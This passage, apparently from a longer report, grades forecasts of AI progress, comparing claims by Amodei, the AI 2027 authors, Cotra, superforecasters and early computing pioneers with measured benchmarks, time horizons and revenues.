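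METR's simple model doesn't treat coding and research taste as separate skills, so it has no later stage in which superhuman taste speeds up research further. It also predates the public disclosure of Anthropic's acceleration. Like the AI Futures Project, its author thought that direct estimates of uplift could predict the date better than time horizons, and uplift estimates since then have been higher than most people expected.

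If Erdil is right that limited chips and data would stop the feedback loop early, AI could automate most coding in 2027 and still need years of new chips and practical experience before it could do everything else. So his median of 2040 is compatible with a fairly early Automated Coder, and he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about what happens after that.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once wrote a well-known argument for a slow takeoff. Mowshowitz reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is a warning about what could happen, not a median date for automated coding, so it isn't directly comparable to the other forecasts. But both his warning and the AI Futures Project's forecast depend on the present acceleration continuing long enough to produce far more capable systems.

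The Forecasting Research Institute's milestone is much broader than automated coding. An AI would fail the test if it lagged in a single occupation, so it could take over a company's research and still fail because it did worse than a good lawyer or social worker. The median of 2050 also assumes that the milestone arrives this century, and dropping that assumption could only make the median later. The experts answered months before METR's report, but that probably explains less of the gap than the milestone's breadth does. Many of them may expect other occupations to lack the automatic checks and plentiful data that coding has.

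The wording of a survey question can also change the answer by decades. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every human occupation.

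## Scoring past forecasts

To grade a forecast, we have to settle what it claimed, by when, and how to measure the result, preferably before looking at what happened. Some forecasts are too vague for this. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Anthony Aguirre's warning that humanity had "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, and it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. The collection also includes journalist Kevin Roose's prediction that some company would claim to have built an artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. Anyone will be able to check this prediction, but it covers only what companies claim, not what they have built.

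A count of correct forecasts is hard to interpret without knowing how likely each forecast was to come true. The State of AI Report, an annual review run by investors, graded 69 of its own forecasts and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits, but safer predictions would have scored higher. Giving each forecast a probability makes the record easier to judge. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra checked ten predictions for the year. Each of five fields had one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder task with a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

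A forecast's timing should be scored separately from the consequences it predicts. For example, someone who predicted that AI would write most code by 2025 and put programmers out of work might have been off by a year on the first prediction but wrong about the job losses.

### The first forecasts that computers would program themselves

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made the best-known early forecast in 1960. He thought it "far more likely that the programming occupation will become extinct" than that it would become all-powerful, and added that "more and more, computers will program themselves". The AI researcher Andrew Ng, quoted in Willison (2025), gives this forecast as an example of bad career advice.

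The first part of the forecast compares two extreme futures without giving a date for either. Neither has happened, so we can't score the comparison, although programmers have not become extinct. The second part came true, largely through compilers, which translate a language people can read into instructions for a machine. Early programmers had to break every process into single steps and choose a place in memory for each number. Compilers took over that work, and for decades machines have written nearly all code, measured by instructions executed.

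People kept calling each new advance "automatic programming". In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas traced the phrase back to the 1940s, when it meant automating the punching of paper tape. It later meant translating languages such as Fortran. Parnas concluded that it had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. In the 1980s people hoped to specify what a program should do and have a machine work out how, but Brooks considered writing the specification the hard part.

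The number of programmers grew because the demand for software grew faster than their productivity. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, reports that the number of computers in the United States rose from about 5,400 in 1960 to more than 74,000 in 1970. If each computer had needed the same amount of programming, the same number of programmers would have had to become nearly fourteen times as productive to keep up. The machines were also far more powerful, so people wrote larger programs for them. Edsger Dijkstra, in his 1972 Turing Award lecture *The Humble Programmer*, recalled the "naive expectation" that programming would stop being a problem once better machines arrived.

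Forecasts about other workers did no better. In the 1950s, *Fortune* magazine expected "office robots" to "eliminate the human element" from offices. Ensmenger finds that computers did not displace workers on a large scale, except in a few occupations. Businesses were also slow to benefit. In a 1968 survey, only half of the companies using computers were convinced that the investment had paid off.

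I. J. Good's forecast from the same period has held up better. Good (1962) thought people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language "if and only if" nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both required an analysis of meaning. Language models now do both. He deserves credit for seeing the connection, but not for timing, because he gave no date for either.

### Amodei's 90%

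On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025, transcript). He hedged his twelve-month forecast more, saying that "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of the code. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they had such work, but thought it would eventually take over that work too.

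Press coverage dropped the "may" from Amodei's forecast. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year, and the article warned that this could eliminate thousands of jobs.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* graded the forecast a little over seven months later on the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code. By then Amodei had said in an interview that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, before adding "on many teams". Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote about half of the code merged across the company, and 90% on only a minority of teams.

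| What the forecast might mean | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the code merged at Anthropic | September 2025 | About 50% in October 2025 |
| 90% of all useful code at Anthropic, including scripts used once | September 2025 | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 |
| 90% of code across the industry | September 2025 | Far short |
| "Essentially all" code | March 2026 | Hard to score, because he said only that it "may" happen |

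Anthropic's securities filing later reported that Claude's share of code contributions was above 90% for September 2026, though the company may have passed 90% months earlier. If the measures are comparable, Amodei's forecast came true at his own company between one month and one year late. The forecast was much further off for the industry. In 2026, months after the deadline, AI was generating only about half of the new code even at Google, which makes coding agents.

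Redwood Research also measured how wrong the forecast was. Amodei's wording suggests he gave it about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. A doubter who had given a miss 80% would have assigned 2.3 times as much probability as Amodei to what happened. Forecasters often count this ratio in bits, with one bit for each doubling, so the doubter would lead by 1.2 bits. That is a modest lead, and one forecast isn't enough to tell who is the better forecaster.

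Predictions about the consequences score differently depending on who made them. In September 2025, Amodei complained that people thought his forecast of AI writing 90% of code had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers, which he had never said it would do. But readers could easily assume that engineers would become ten times as productive if AI wrote 90% of the code. Redwood Research guessed that the real gain would be less than twofold.

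Amodei judges his own record leniently. He later told Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". A forecast for the next six months would almost never count as wrong if it were scored with that margin.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* is easier to grade because its authors filled it with numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality was moving along the scenario's timeline. If the scenario predicts an event ten months after publication and it takes twenty, the pace is 50%. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, but the individual results varied a great deal:

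| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last comparison comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

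The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, so that several predictions on one subject wouldn't dominate. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median 84%.

To score their time horizon forecast, the forecasters had to decide which version of it to use. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. People who had seen only the graph would reasonably grade the forecasters on it.

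AI's contribution to research is even harder to grade, because the forecasters estimate the outcome as well as predicting it. In February they scored it as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. In November they inferred from METR's report that it was five months ahead of schedule. AI improved a lot in between, but part of the change in score may come from using different evidence.

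A preliminary update in July raised the estimated overall pace to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. The August calculation left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which AI had fallen far short of, so the rise is not all due to faster progress.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff it placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Adjusting the dates this way assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order. The group's worst error by August was about AI's effect on public opinion. They had expected AI to become far more prominent, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. In the scenario, China also merges its AI projects into a national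 effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

### Overtaken within weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by year's end. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance to a result below 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

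In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that by 5 March the forecast already looked "much too conservative". The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very imprecise, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if METR could still measure it.

In November METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. By that figure, the January forecast was nearly right and the March revision was almost four times too high. The comparison is not entirely fair, because METR had switched to harder tasks. Cotra had also correctly predicted that METR would struggle to find software tasks long enough to test the year's best models. Still, overreacting to one surprising result can make a forecast less accurate.

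The AI Futures Project had a worse surprise in November, when it inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up. In August, even its most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. A forecaster who had said 16% would have scored at least two bits better than the model, a larger gain than the doubter made from Amodei's miss. But this score is provisional, because the 1.7 depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If the true figure is 1.3, the model was not badly wrong.

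### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters (people with exceptional records in predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. A good rule would have been to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Anthropic's progress to 90% fits that rule.

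| Measure | Forecast | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
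| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most but still far too low on both tests. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He says he also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Early on, going from 10% to 20% can take no more progress than going from 2% to 4%, so a low score can climb very quickly.

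His own forecast was that leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026. That may turn out too high, though he thinks the result could still fall within his range.

Superforecasters had made the same kind of mistake before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants had underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and superforecasters were the furthest off. Open Philanthropy likewise found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress, even in a tournament with cash prizes. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, where expecting little change usually works, but that approach works badly for a quantity that doubles every few months.

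Other groups did well, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey that asked people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of that year. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were about right on research engineering and fairly close on computer use. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified (Lifland and Kokotajlo report a forecast of 88% and a result of 81%). Experts have also done well over longer periods. In a survey six years before ChatGPT, AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls their answers, taken together, "just right".

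The claim that "almost everyone underestimated AI" is true of the forecasts that Todd scored, but not of every group, year or test. The large misses are also not independent, because many of them came from doubting that the faster trend would continue. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected for this at the end of 2025. Many forecasters have already made that correction, and some may have overcorrected, so it would be wrong to move all of today's forecasts earlier because last year's were too late.

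### Right about the test, wrong about the work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the usual way of grading forecasts by comparing benchmark forecasts with new data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. By Naam's numbers, the time horizon in real use at an 80% success rate was about 12 minutes for OpenAI's AI and about nine minutes for Google's. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

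If he is right, *AI 2027* scored best on time horizons, a measure that is weak evidence about AI research. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict.

Part of the gap may arise because staff sometimes ask for things that are impossible or too vague for anyone to do. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were like that, the 80% horizon would be zero however good the AI was. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic may be far ahead. Both are hard to rule out because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data. But a gap of thirtyfold or more is too large to ignore, and AI also does worse in METR's own tests when success is hard to score.

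### What the record supports

Williams points out that the usual claims about AI combine a view of its direction with a view of its speed and scale. The people who expected machines to write code have been right about the direction since 1960. Most of the recent forecasts of how fast AI would progress were too low, especially in mathematics, and the exceptions came mainly from company leaders and *AI 2027*.

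People who expected quick effects on the wider economy did less well. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly anyone predicted, but a company can earn $65 billion a year without visibly changing an economy of tens of trillions of dollars. The lack of a large change is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, which would begin inside a few companies and could be well under way before it affected national statistics.

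A track record of forecasting benchmark results is weak evidence of skill at forecasting an intelligence explosion, because the past trends include no examples of AI doing the research by itself. The one old forecast whose deadline has passed was wrong. In 1965, I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

None of the recent forecasts has reached its target date. In March 2025 Amodei gave 70–80% odds that within two to four years AI would match Nobel prizewinners in many fields and do any job a person can do remotely. The earliest date in that range is March 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.
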